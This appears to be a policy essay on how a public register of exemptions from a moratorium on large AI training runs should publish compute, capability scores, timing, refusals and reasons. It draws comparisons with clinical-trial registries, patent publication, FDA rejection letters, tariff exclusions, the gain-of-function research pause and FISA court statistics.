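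The band on compute has a different fault, because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has exceeded a ceiling they know only roughly. Developer A could use 4.5×10^24 FLOP, 50% more than the granting body allowed, and stay within its published band. Rounding the amount used does less harm, because the inspectors have the exact figure. The best entry therefore takes the ceiling, purpose and dates from the exact column, rounds the compute used to one significant figure, and takes the site's capacity from the banded column.

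The granting body could also keep the unrounded record and publish a commitment, a short code that later shows whether anyone has altered it.

### Whether to publish a capability score

All nine fields describe the permission and the run, and only the outcome relates to what the model can do. Outsiders would learn more from a direct measure of capability in each entry than from FLOP. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested one that most of the industry had kept secret.

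The measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Developers keep some text out of the training data and then feed it to the model one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token they note the probability, p, that the model had given to the one that really came next. Over n tokens, the score is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower score means better prediction, and perfect prediction would give zero. Researchers also call the score cross-entropy loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that laboratories should compare their models by this score and use it in shared safety standards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities, on test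 data from its internal code. The middle column here converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the natural logarithms that are usual in the field:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
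| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and says OpenAI decided to publish its progress despite the competitive sensitivity. UA.News describes this as a promise to publish results regularly.

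Laboratories cannot yet compare their scores, as Pachocki accepts in the caveats that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. They use different test data, train on different mixtures and split text into tokens differently. The difference in tokens alone changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well, each with a total loss of 250 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that splits the code into 250 tokens scores 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 300 scores 0.83. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.25 nats or about 0.36 bits per byte.

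Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte for this reason, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft had just reported a score of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base. It could do so only because it splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. A register would need a common test set that no developer had seen, kept by someone other than a developer.

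Pachocki's other caveats make the score less useful as a limit. It measures only the main phase of training, so it misses what models gain from later training in reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they are nearly three years apart and OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. Nobody knows the lowest possible score on real text, and near that floor small improvements in the score could mean large gains in ability. OpenAI admits that the test data are few, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the company's curve is an artefact of the measurement.

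Publishing scores also puts the developer at a disadvantage. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that frontier laboratories usually guard such data as trade secrets, and Pachocki concedes that competitors now have a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that the figures cannot be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. But OpenAI's willingness is weak evidence, because it chose the moment and the test, and had something to gain if its own measure became the industry's standard. A register would require a score from every exempted run as it finished, and a series of such scores would give competitors a far better capability roadmap than a series of FLOP totals.

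For these reasons the score should not be a public field, but it could still be useful among the oversight conditions. Inspectors could measure the medical model on a secret set of general text and computer code at the start, middle and end of training. If the developer slipped a large amount of code into the data in the third week, the model would probably become much better at predicting code, which would lower its score. The inspectors would compare the model with earlier versions of itself, so differences between laboratories would not matter. The public entry would record only whether the score had stayed above the agreed limit.

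The test has gaps. A model could get somewhat better at code from medical data that contain a little code, so the inspectors would need to leave a margin when they set the limit. A developer could also keep to the limit during the run and teach the model to write code afterwards, so the rules on post-training would have to cover that.

If states based the moratorium itself on capability, as PauseAI's proposal partly does, a model's capability score would determine whether its training run needed an exemption. Entries would then have to show whether the model finished above the threshold, but a published yes or no would be enough.

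### The repository in the Paris declaration

Detailed safety results could go in a shared public repository instead of the register. A meeting of leaders, companies and researchers on 9 November 2026 produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories agree to create such a repository and to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them. The repository could hold the methods and results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as well as benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results.

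A common format would suit the outcome field. The entry for the medical run could give one line on the result and link to the full assessment, so the register's staff would not have to judge safety tests themselves. But the declaration concerns frontier models, and a specialised medical model might never qualify. It also leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive. The repository would cover finished evaluations, and the declaration has no provision for declaring a run in advance or publishing its size.

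The number of signatories depends on the version. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, whose leaders had taken part in the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. It lists nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI, and no civil-society groups. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need quick results, but the Canadian text does not.

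Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. The declaration remains open, but the two states that most moratorium proposals depend on have not yet signed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed as companies, so their findings could appear in the repository without any commitment from the US government.

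Nothing compels the signatories to fill the repository. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* describes a political declaration without sanctions or binding deadlines, and BetaKit could not establish how anyone would enforce it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents, but that voluntary standards had failed before because there were no regulators to follow them up. The falling scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index support his view. Under an exemption register, by contrast, a developer that leaves a field empty can lose its permission to train.

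## Deciding when to publish

A complete entry for the medical run helps outsiders only if they can read it in time to act. If it appears a year late, a journalist can still report an abuse, but nobody can stop the run. Publishing it before the granting body has decided tells competitors about a product that may never exist. Clinical-trial registries are the best guide to timing, because drug and device companies have faced publication deadlines for about twenty years and researchers have counted how many meet them.

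### Five possible moments

Suppose the medical developer applies on day −30, which gives the granting body the 30 days that the MIRI draft allows. The body grants the exemption on day 0, training runs from day 30 to day 65, and the permission expires on day 86. The 30 days between approval and the start of training give other people time to read the entry and object. The entry filled in earlier left only 11 days.

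| Publication | Day | What others can still do | What competitors gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On application | −30 | Argue against the exemption before the decision | News of plans that may come to nothing |
| On grant | 0 | Ask for a review before training starts | 65 days' notice of the finished model |
| At the start | 30 | Watch the site and alert inspectors | 35 days' notice |
| At the end | 65 | Compare the result with the permission, oppose the next one | No notice |
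| A year after the grant | 365 | Look for patterns across many runs | Mostly old news |

Publishing applications before a decision would give objectors the most influence, but it would also let companies signal their plans to one another, as US airlines did with future fares. Under European law on clinical trials, nothing in an application may become public before the decision unless there is an overriding public interest, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023). An AI register could follow the same rule and still send applications to the other governments in the agreement, which could object before an exemption is granted.

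In the 30 days between grant and start, the developer's 2,000 chips could perform about 2.6×10^24 FLOP, almost enough for a second medical run, so inspectors should start reading the chips' records on day 0. The granting body should also be able to dismiss weak objections quickly, or competitors would file them just to delay the run.

### Why trials register before they start

Medical researchers wanted early registration because trials with disappointing results often went unpublished, and people who didn't know a trial had begun couldn't ask what it found. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among trials from before a 2007 law made registration and reporting compulsory, 29 were not positive.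 Researchers never published ten of these and published seven with a misleading interpretation, but they published all 72 positive trials without misleading interpretations. Among the trials covered by the law, six were not positive, and researchers published all six, one of them misleadingly. Six is a small sample, and the study does not cover trials of drugs that failed to win approval.

Journal editors required trial registration before the law did. From 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to publish a trial unless its researchers had registered it before enrolling anyone, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*. In 2008 the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, adopted the same principle, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California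 universities* notes.

American law is looser. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for a trial, has until 21 days after the first participant enrols to submit registration information. For drug trials, the government then has up to 30 days to post it, according to FindLaw's *By when will the NIH Director post clinical trial registration information* (2025).

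Those few weeks matter little in a trial that lasts for years, but they are too long a delay for a register of training runs. After 21 days the medical run would have used about 1.8×10^24 FLOP, well over the limit where the MIRI draft's ban begins. The entry could appear as late as 51 days after the start, 16 days after the run ended. The register therefore needs the editors' rule, with each entry made public before training starts.

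### Deferrals in American and European rules

American law lets some sponsors publish much later. If a trial tests a medical device that the FDA has never approved or cleared, the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, does not post the registration until the FDA approves the device, and then must post it within 30 days. Sponsors of trials begun since January 2017 can choose earlier posting. The rule keeps a new device secret from competitors until it is ready for sale. But it sets no final date, so if the FDA never approves the device, the public may never learn that anyone tested it on patients.

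The rules on results are tighter. Sponsors normally owe results within a year of the primary completion date, when they collect the last measurement for the trial's main question. This applies to unapproved drugs too, unless the sponsor obtains a delay or waiver (LexBlog, 2016). A company can obtain a delay by certifying that it is seeking approval. The results are then due 30 days after the earliest of several events in the approval process, with a maximum delay of two years, according to the National Library of Medicine, which maintains the registry. A sponsor can also request an extension in writing if it shows good cause and estimates a new date.

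The European Union tried a more generous system and gave it up. Its Clinical Trials Information System opened in January 2022 and let sponsors postpone publishing key documents, including the protocol (the detailed plan of a trial), for up to seven years after the trial ended. The European Medicines Agency's board abolished the option in October 2023, and the new rules took effect on 18 June 2024. The agency gave mostly practical reasons: deferrals were complex to manage and keep secure, users were unsure how they worked, and many published documents were so heavily redacted that they were of little use to patients. It did not accuse sponsors of using deferrals to hide anything, so the change is stronger evidence that long deferrals are hard to run than that companies abuse them.

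The new rules replaced requests to delay publication with a fixed timetable. For trials that test whether a treatment works, the protocol becomes public when the first country decides on the application. For the earliest trials in adults, the title, sponsor, medical condition and sites become public immediately, and the protocol and results become public 30 months after the trial ends. Some documents will appear later than under the old rules, as JD Supra points out, but sponsors cannot postpone them further. Product doses also stay confidential for 30 months in some trials.

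The change unfortunately reduced what is published about older trials. EMA's *CTIS Bitesize Talk* (2024) explains that the agency would publish no documents from applications submitted before 18 June 2024, regardless of whether the sponsor had used a deferral or the documents had already been public. It publishes them only if the sponsor later files certain changes to the trial. A company that had postponed publishing its protocol for seven years may therefore never have to publish it.

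### How many sponsors meet their deadlines

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, is the best large study of American deadlines for reporting trial results. They downloaded the whole registry on 16 September 2019, when it held 316,342 trials, and used its data fields to identify the 4,209 whose results were due under the 2007 law and its 2017 regulations. They excluded another 666, about one in seven of the trials otherwise due, because the registry had granted a delay.

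Sponsors had submitted results within the year for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials, or 40.9 per cent. Including late submissions, 63.8 per cent had results and 1,523 trials had none. The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate of any group, at 31.4 per cent.

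The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no fines or other public enforcement action. The FDA told them in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance. The share of trials reported on time stopped improving in July 2018, six months after the first results fell due. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much fines would have helped. Sponsors submitted many more results as the deadline approached, so the deadline itself had some effect. The FDA published its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021.

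Reporting is no better elsewhere. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials on the older European register, where sponsors also had a year to post results, and found that 49.5 per cent had complied. A later study, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that as of October 2020 only 26 trials, or 1.6 per cent, had reported results in line with WHO's best practice. The mean time to posting was 981 days. But American law applied to only four of the trials without results, and universities may have published some findings elsewhere. The comparison is therefore a rough guide to what happens when deadlines have no legal force.

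Sponsors complied much more often when they wanted something from the regulator. In the study by Zou and colleagues, all 41 trials covered by the 2007 law had results in the registry, compared with 10 of 101 earlier trials. Sponsors reported 32 of the 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval. These companies had a successful product to sell, so they may have been more careful than most. Still, regulators could easily build the same incentive into an exemption register, since a developer that has had one exemption will often want another.

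Registries also give sponsors ways to hide missed deadlines. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid reporting. American law partly deals with this by holding sponsors to the dates in their own records, even if those dates are outdated. But for reasons of commercial confidentiality, ClinicalTrials.gov does not reveal whether a trial belongs to an application for a new drug, so DeVito and colleagues had to drop trials from their count wherever that fact decided whether the law applied.

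### Patents and the 18-month rule

Patent offices have used a fixed delay for decades. Before 2000 the United States published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A 1999 law required publication 18 months after filing, from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors. Congress added an exception for applicants who gave up patent protection abroad.

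*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested the effects of earlier publication by comparing 316,563 American patent applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. That office had published applications at 18 months since 1977, so the European applications show what would have happened without the American change. Later inventors cited the American patents 14.7 per cent more often over ten years, and the first citations came sooner. Very similar patents became less common, which suggests that fewer companies were duplicating one another's work. In the version published in 2023, Hegde and colleagues report that listed companies in fields with unusually slow patent grants raised their research spending by 4 per cent.

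Hegde and Luo found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that biomedical inventors also licensed their inventions about ten months earlier after the change.

The laureates' fears therefore look exaggerated, but the result does not directly apply to a moratorium. Once a patent is granted, the applicant can claim royalties from anyone who uses the published invention, while an AI developer has no such right over facts in a register. The patent rule was also meant to help rivals learn faster, whereas states that had agreed to halt large training runs would not want to speed up progress. The patent evidence supports publishing entries more strongly than publishing methods, because an entry can discourage duplication without teaching anyone how to train a model.

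### Three timetables for the medical run

The next table compares publication of the nine fields at grant, at the end of the run and a year after the grant:

| Field | At grant (day 0) | At the end (day 65) | A year after grant (day 365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry number, related runs | Others can spot a split run before it starts | They can oppose the next part | All the parts finished long ago |
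| Holder and state | A refused competitor can ask for a review | It can cite the case in its next application | The holder has had time for eight more runs |
| Purpose | Experts can question it, but competitors get 65 days' notice | Experts can compare it with the finished model | The product may already be on sale |
| Legal ground | Other states can challenge an approval by default | They can only complain | They can count such approvals |
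| Compute ceiling | Experts can say that it is too high | They can compare it with the amount used | Competitors gain little from it |
| Start and end dates | Observers know when to watch the site | They can search records from the time | Competitors can no longer time a launch by them |
| Expiry | Neighbours can report chips that run after day 86 | They still have 21 days to prepare | The date passed nine months ago |
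| Oversight conditions | Critics can ask for stricter checks | They can ask whether the checks took place | They can compare conditions across runs |
| Status and outcome | "Approved, not started" | "Finished", with the inspectors' finding to follow | The full result |

It is clearly best to publish the entry number, legal ground and expiry date when the exemption is granted, because they reveal almost nothing to competitors. The holder's name, the dates and the oversight conditions reveal a little more, but outsiders need them while the run is under way. The outcome cannot be published until the run ends.

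It is harder to decide when to publish purpose and compute, because both critics and competitors benefit most from seeing them before the run starts. For the medical run, the register could publish the coarser wording "drug safety, with no more than 1 per cent computer code" at grant and the exact purpose, predicting liver damage, later. It should publish the compute ceiling at grant, since a critic who first reads it on day 65 cannot prevent an oversized run. A developer close to the frontier has a better case for publishing a range first and the exact ceiling later, because close rivals could react to the exact figure.

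Publishing everything at the end of the run has the same weakness as the trials marked "ongoing". A developer that paused the medical run on day 64 could keep it out of the register for as long as the pause lasted. The public also could not tell a delayed entry from an approval that officials never meant to announce.

### How long a delay protects a roadmap

Deferring publication protects a developer only until its competitors catch up by other means. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that the United States leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months, which gives a rough idea of how long that takes. A detail withheld for a year after the medical run's exemption was granted would stay secret for 300 days after the run ended, about two months longer than the upper estimate. The European seven-year deferral would last ten to twenty-one times as long as the lead, and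 the patent rule's 18 months would last two to four times as long.

The estimate is only a guide. It covers the most capable general models of two countries, and a small medical developer might keep its lead for years because nobody else has its data. A moratorium would also slow everyone down, so facts about a frontier run would go out of date more slowly. The project's longer estimate, roughly a year if the United States stopped, is a reason to delay publication longer for the few exempted runs near the frontier than for the rest.

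Long delays are also worse for the public when runs grow quickly. The developer in the example triples its registered computation every four months. If each entry appeared a year after its grant, readers would see the first run, of 10^24 FLOP, just as the developer was starting one about 30 times larger, at roughly 3×10^25 FLOP.

### Rules for delays

When it grants an exemption, the granting body should set a calendar date for publishing each withheld field. An event such as the model's release may never happen, just as the FDA may never approve a device. A limit of 180 days after the planned end of the run would suit most developers, since it falls in the middle of the four-to-eight-month estimate. For the medical run, that would be day 245. Runs near the frontier could have up to a year.

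The entry should appear when the exemption is granted, with a visible placeholder for anything missing. The purpose field might read "Drug safety; exact purpose withheld at the developer's request until day 245". Readers would then know that something is missing, who asked for the delay and when it ends. Researchers counting late entries would not have to leave out uncertain cases the way DeVito and colleagues did.

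The developer should file the full text with its application, so that the register's software can publish it automatically on the date. Clinical-trial registries cannot do this with results, because sponsors have to write them after the trial. In the American study, sponsors had not done so for more than a third of the trials whose results were due. An AI register has to wait only for the outcome, which the inspectors should write. If they have not filed it within, say, 14 days after the run ends, the entry should automatically change to "overdue". An entry should never show a run as still under way after the entry's expiry date.

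A developer could ask for one extension, at least 30 days before a withheld field is due to be published. The register should publish the request, the reason and the proposed new date. If the granting body has not decided by the original date, the field should become public, so that delay cannot extend secrecy. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, agency inaction counts as approval of a run.

A holder with a late or false entry should also be barred automatically from getting another exemption until it files or corrects the entry, so that the penalty doesn't depend on a court case or a reluctant official. The same rule should apply to states that train models themselves, since the American government was the worst at meeting its own deadlines for trials. If the inspectors caused the delay, the granting body should have to explain this in the entry, and the delay should not affect the developer's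 next application.

States will probably revise the register's rules as the technology changes, as EMA did with its own rules within two years. Any revision should keep the publication dates already set. Otherwise, a developer that accepted a six-month delay might never have to publish.

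## Publishing refusals and reasons

Even if a register publishes every exemption on time, it leaves out the applicants who were refused. Suppose three developers each ask to train a drug-safety model with about 3×10^24 FLOP, and the granting body approves two of them. Readers see two reasonable entries but don't know that the third developer had a similar plan and fewer personal connections to the officials, so they can't tell whether the granting body applied the same test to everyone.

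If the register omits the refusal, readers also lose track of the third developer, which might rent chips in another country and ask that government to sponsor the same run, or split the run into parts that need no exemption. The reasons for the two grants are also hard to judge without the refusal. If the granting body says it approved both models because they serve public health, a reader who knows it refused a third model with the same purpose will ask what the real difference was.

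Publishing refusals has drawbacks. Investors and customers may read a refusal as a judgment on the company, even if officials only found the application incomplete. And if officials explain that they refused a run because its training method looked too powerful, they draw attention to the method.

### Drug refusals in the companies' own words

When the FDA cannot approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. Until 2025 it kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so companies could describe a refusal as they liked. The European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015).

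In 2015 FDA staff published a comparison of 61 such letters with the companies' press releases in the British Medical Journal, which AJMC's *Should FDA's Complete Response Letter Be Public Knowledge?* (2015) summarises. They took letters from August 2008 to June 2013, divided each one into separate statements and looked for every statement in the matching press release:

- For 11 letters, the company issued no press release. For another 13, the release contained none of the letter's statements.
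- Overall, the companies passed on 93 of the FDA's 687 statements, or 14 per cent.
- The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 of those companies said so.
- In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among treated patients. One company mentioned it.

The overall figure overstates the problem, because a press release can reasonably skip minor points about labelling or manufacturing. The omitted deaths are harder to excuse. In a later study by FDA staff, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined letters in which the agency had refused even to begin a review. They found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them. In both studies the regulator assessed companies' accounts of its own decisions, and outsiders could not check the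 comparison while the letters stayed secret.

### What changed when the FDA published the letters

On 10 July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved, and called this "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of the letters were already public. The larger change came on 4 September, when the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. The public had never before had access to letters of that kind, according to Wicks and Butler (2025) in *Radical Transparency, Act II*. The FDA promised to release new letters promptly, leaving in company names and removing trade secrets.

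Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say companies now disclose more about refusals, since anyone can compare their account with the letter. Disc Medicine, for example, published its own letter when it announced a refusal in February 2026. But one of the analysts, Ritu Baral of TD Cowen, said she had yet to see a formal measurement, so it is unclear how far the 14 per cent has risen.

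The objections came mostly from the refused companies. Capricor, whose cell therapy the FDA had turned down, complained that the agency had given it no notice before publishing and had misread its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm claimed that officials had left sensitive details in several letters and that one letter gave competitors a "roadmap" to approval. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* adds that FDA regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential, so publishing a letter about an unannounced application may break the agency's own rules.

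The FDA stopped publishing that month. It posted 14 more letters on 10 July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*), while it proposed a rule to end the presumption of confidentiality and asked Congress for explicit authority. Publication appeared to have stopped again by 12 November (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

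States could avoid much of this trouble by requiring publication in the agreement, so that every applicant knows the rule before applying. The granting body should also show the applicant the text of a refusal a few days before publishing it, and allow the applicant to attach a short reply. The applicant could then point out an error or a trade secret, but not veto the text.

Companies that expect a refusal sometimes withdraw before it becomes formal. *New drug submissions in Canada* counted 272 new drugs that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022, of which it approved 257. Companies withdrew 14 submissions, 11 of them after the regulator had found faults that would have prevented approval. Only two submissions ended in a formal negative notice. A list of refusals that omitted withdrawals would have missed most of the failures.

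### Who got out of American tariffs

The best evidence that outsiders can use refusals to test for favouritism comes from the tariffs that the Trump administration began to impose on Chinese goods in 2018. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude a product. The office published the requests and its decisions, including the refusals.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, collected all 52,747 requests and kept the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete records. USTR had approved 14.6 per cent of these. They matched each company with its lobbying spending and the donations of its political action committee, the body through which an American company's employees give to campaigns. All the spending came from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs, so companies could not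 have made the donations to avoid them.

The study estimated how the chance of approval changed with each kind of spending, while holding constant such things as the company's size, its industry and the type of product. A "typical step" here means one standard deviation, the usual distance between a company and the average:

| A typical step up in | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans, who held the White House | +3.94 percentage points |
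| Donations to Democrats | −3.40 points |
| Lobbying | +2.15 points |

These effects are large, given that only about one request in seven succeeds. The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most revealing. Lobbying might help because lobbyists give officials useful information, but that cannot explain why donating to the other party would hurt. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 of the roughly 1,020 approvals in their sample.

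The official criteria also mattered. Products that featured in China's industrial strategy almost never got an exclusion, and this factor affected decisions far more than donations did. Political influence changed decisions at the margin, so someone reading individual decisions would hardly notice it.

Fotak and colleagues ran the same test on 14,671 requests for relief from the steel and aluminium tariffs and found no link to political spending. The Commerce Department decided these requests under an inspector general's oversight and with public comment, so the result suggests that oversight helps. However, Commerce approved about 89 per cent of them, which left officials less opportunity to favour particular companies. The study also covers only listed companies and one administration, and the lobbying effect becomes statistically uncertain in several checks. Companies do not donate at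 random, so some unmeasured difference between donors might explain part of the pattern.

The USTR process also shows how weak a published reason can be. According to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade*, officials weighed five factors, such as whether the product was available outside China, none of them decisive. The general counsel made the final recommendation and did not have to record a reason. In one file the auditors sampled, the general counsel had reversed a reviewer's advice to refuse, and the comment box was empty. GAO concluded that the office could not be reasonably sure it had treated requests consistently. GAO could still sort about 46,000 refusals by their main stated reason, most often a failure to show severe economic harm. Coded reasons let outsiders count refusals by reason, but outsiders also need to know when senior officials have overruled the staff.

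Researchers could not repeat the tariff study on a small register. If the granting body approved half of 100 applications a year, and 50 of the applicants came from powerful states, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between their approval rate and that of the other applicants. That is five times the effect of Republican donations in the tariff study. Critics would have to compare similar applications one by one, which is possible only if the register lists the size and purpose of each run and the reasons for the decision in the same form for refusals as for grants.

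Publication did not stop the favouritism. Investors even seem to have expected it, since the shares of well-connected companies rose less on news of an approval. But publication seems to have done little harm to refused applicants, whose shares fell by only about 0.1 per cent over five days. Most of them were large companies that expected a refusal, though, and a start-up with a single model would have more to lose.

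### Exceptions to a pause on virus research

An American research pause was closer to a moratorium with exemptions, but involved much less disclosure. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. ASPR's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), from the health department's emergency-preparedness office, explains how a scientist could get an exception. The scientist contacted the official in charge of the grant, whose staff checked whether the pause applied and whether the work might qualify. The head of the funding agency then had to determine in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Staff would tell the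 scientist the result, but the guidance does not provide for telling the public.

The government expected its review to take a year, but the funding pause lasted more than three, until the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended it with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) on 19 December 2017. Officials first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports an interview in which Francis Collins, then NIH director, said the final number was 21 and that 10 had received exceptions. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* also gives 21, but the count of exceptions comes only from that interview. If it is right, officials exempted nearly half the projects they had paused, and the public learned the total when the pause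 was over.

A refusal did not necessarily stop an experiment, because the pause covered only federal money. For work already funded by grants, NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* only encouraged scientists to stop voluntarily. Someone who was refused an exception could look for private or foreign funding, and without a list of refusals outsiders would not know whom to ask whether the work had continued.

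After the pause, a health-department panel reviewed proposals of this kind before they could be funded. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four:

| Referred to the panel | Decision | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, two projects on bird flu | Acceptable with changes; funds released in 2019 | Titles and details of the awards |
| 2019, a network of influenza centres | Riskiest part refused, the rest funded | Title and details of the funded part |
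| 2024, mostly high-risk work | Refused entirely | Nothing but the year and the result |

The department did not announce the two approvals, which the journal Science revealed in February 2019. The department said it could not release the panel's reviews because they contained proprietary information. ASPR says it withheld information about the 2024 project because proposal information stays private when the work is not funded. That rule applies to grant applications in general, however dangerous the proposed work. As a result, the public knows least about the project that the panel found wholly unacceptable.

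A better argument for that silence is that explaining which changes to which virus worried the panel could have guided someone with worse intentions. The same could happen with an AI run. Suppose a developer applies to test a training method that would match a frontier model's ability with a tenth of the computation, and the granting body refuses because its experts think the method would work. Any hidden laboratory that read a full account of the refusal would learn what to try. But the danger lies in the method, so the body could publish the year, the size of the run and the responsible state without helping anyone repeat it.

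### Counting decisions that stay secret

For some applications, such as those for classified runs, the register will be unable to give a public reason for its decision. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has published yearly figures on decisions of that kind for decades. Its judges decide in secret, usually after hearing only government lawyers, whether officials may spy on suspected foreign agents in the United States. From 1979 to 2012 they refused 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications.

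Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, replied in letters to senators in 2013 that the approval figures covered only final applications. The court's lawyers read drafts first, and the government often changed or dropped a request when it learned of a judge's doubts. Walton reported that 24.4 per cent of matters over three months that year had undergone substantive changes. He noted that judges refused ordinary criminal wiretaps just as rarely, turning down five of 13,593 requests from 2008 to 2012.

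After a 2015 reform, the administrative office of the federal courts began to publish its own yearly count. It includes drafts that the government withdrew when it heard that a judge would refuse them:

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Changed | Refused in part | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 |
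| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 |

The fuller count supports Walton. In 2017 the judges changed or refused about 29 per cent of applications, although they refused fewer than 2 per cent outright. But the count does not show that their information was true. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications that the judges had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign.

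A granting body that refuses two classified runs out of a hundred might be lax, or it might have talked weak applicants out of applying. Its yearly count should separate applications granted as requested, granted with changes, refused, and withdrawn after staff objected. It should also give the total FLOP requested and allowed, much as the Montreal Protocol's panel does with methyl bromide, using broad ranges when there are few runs. Readers would learn more from seeing that ministries asked for 5×10^25 FLOP and got 4.9×10^25 than from any refusal rate, though only inspectors could find out whether the applications were honest.

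### Telling other governments

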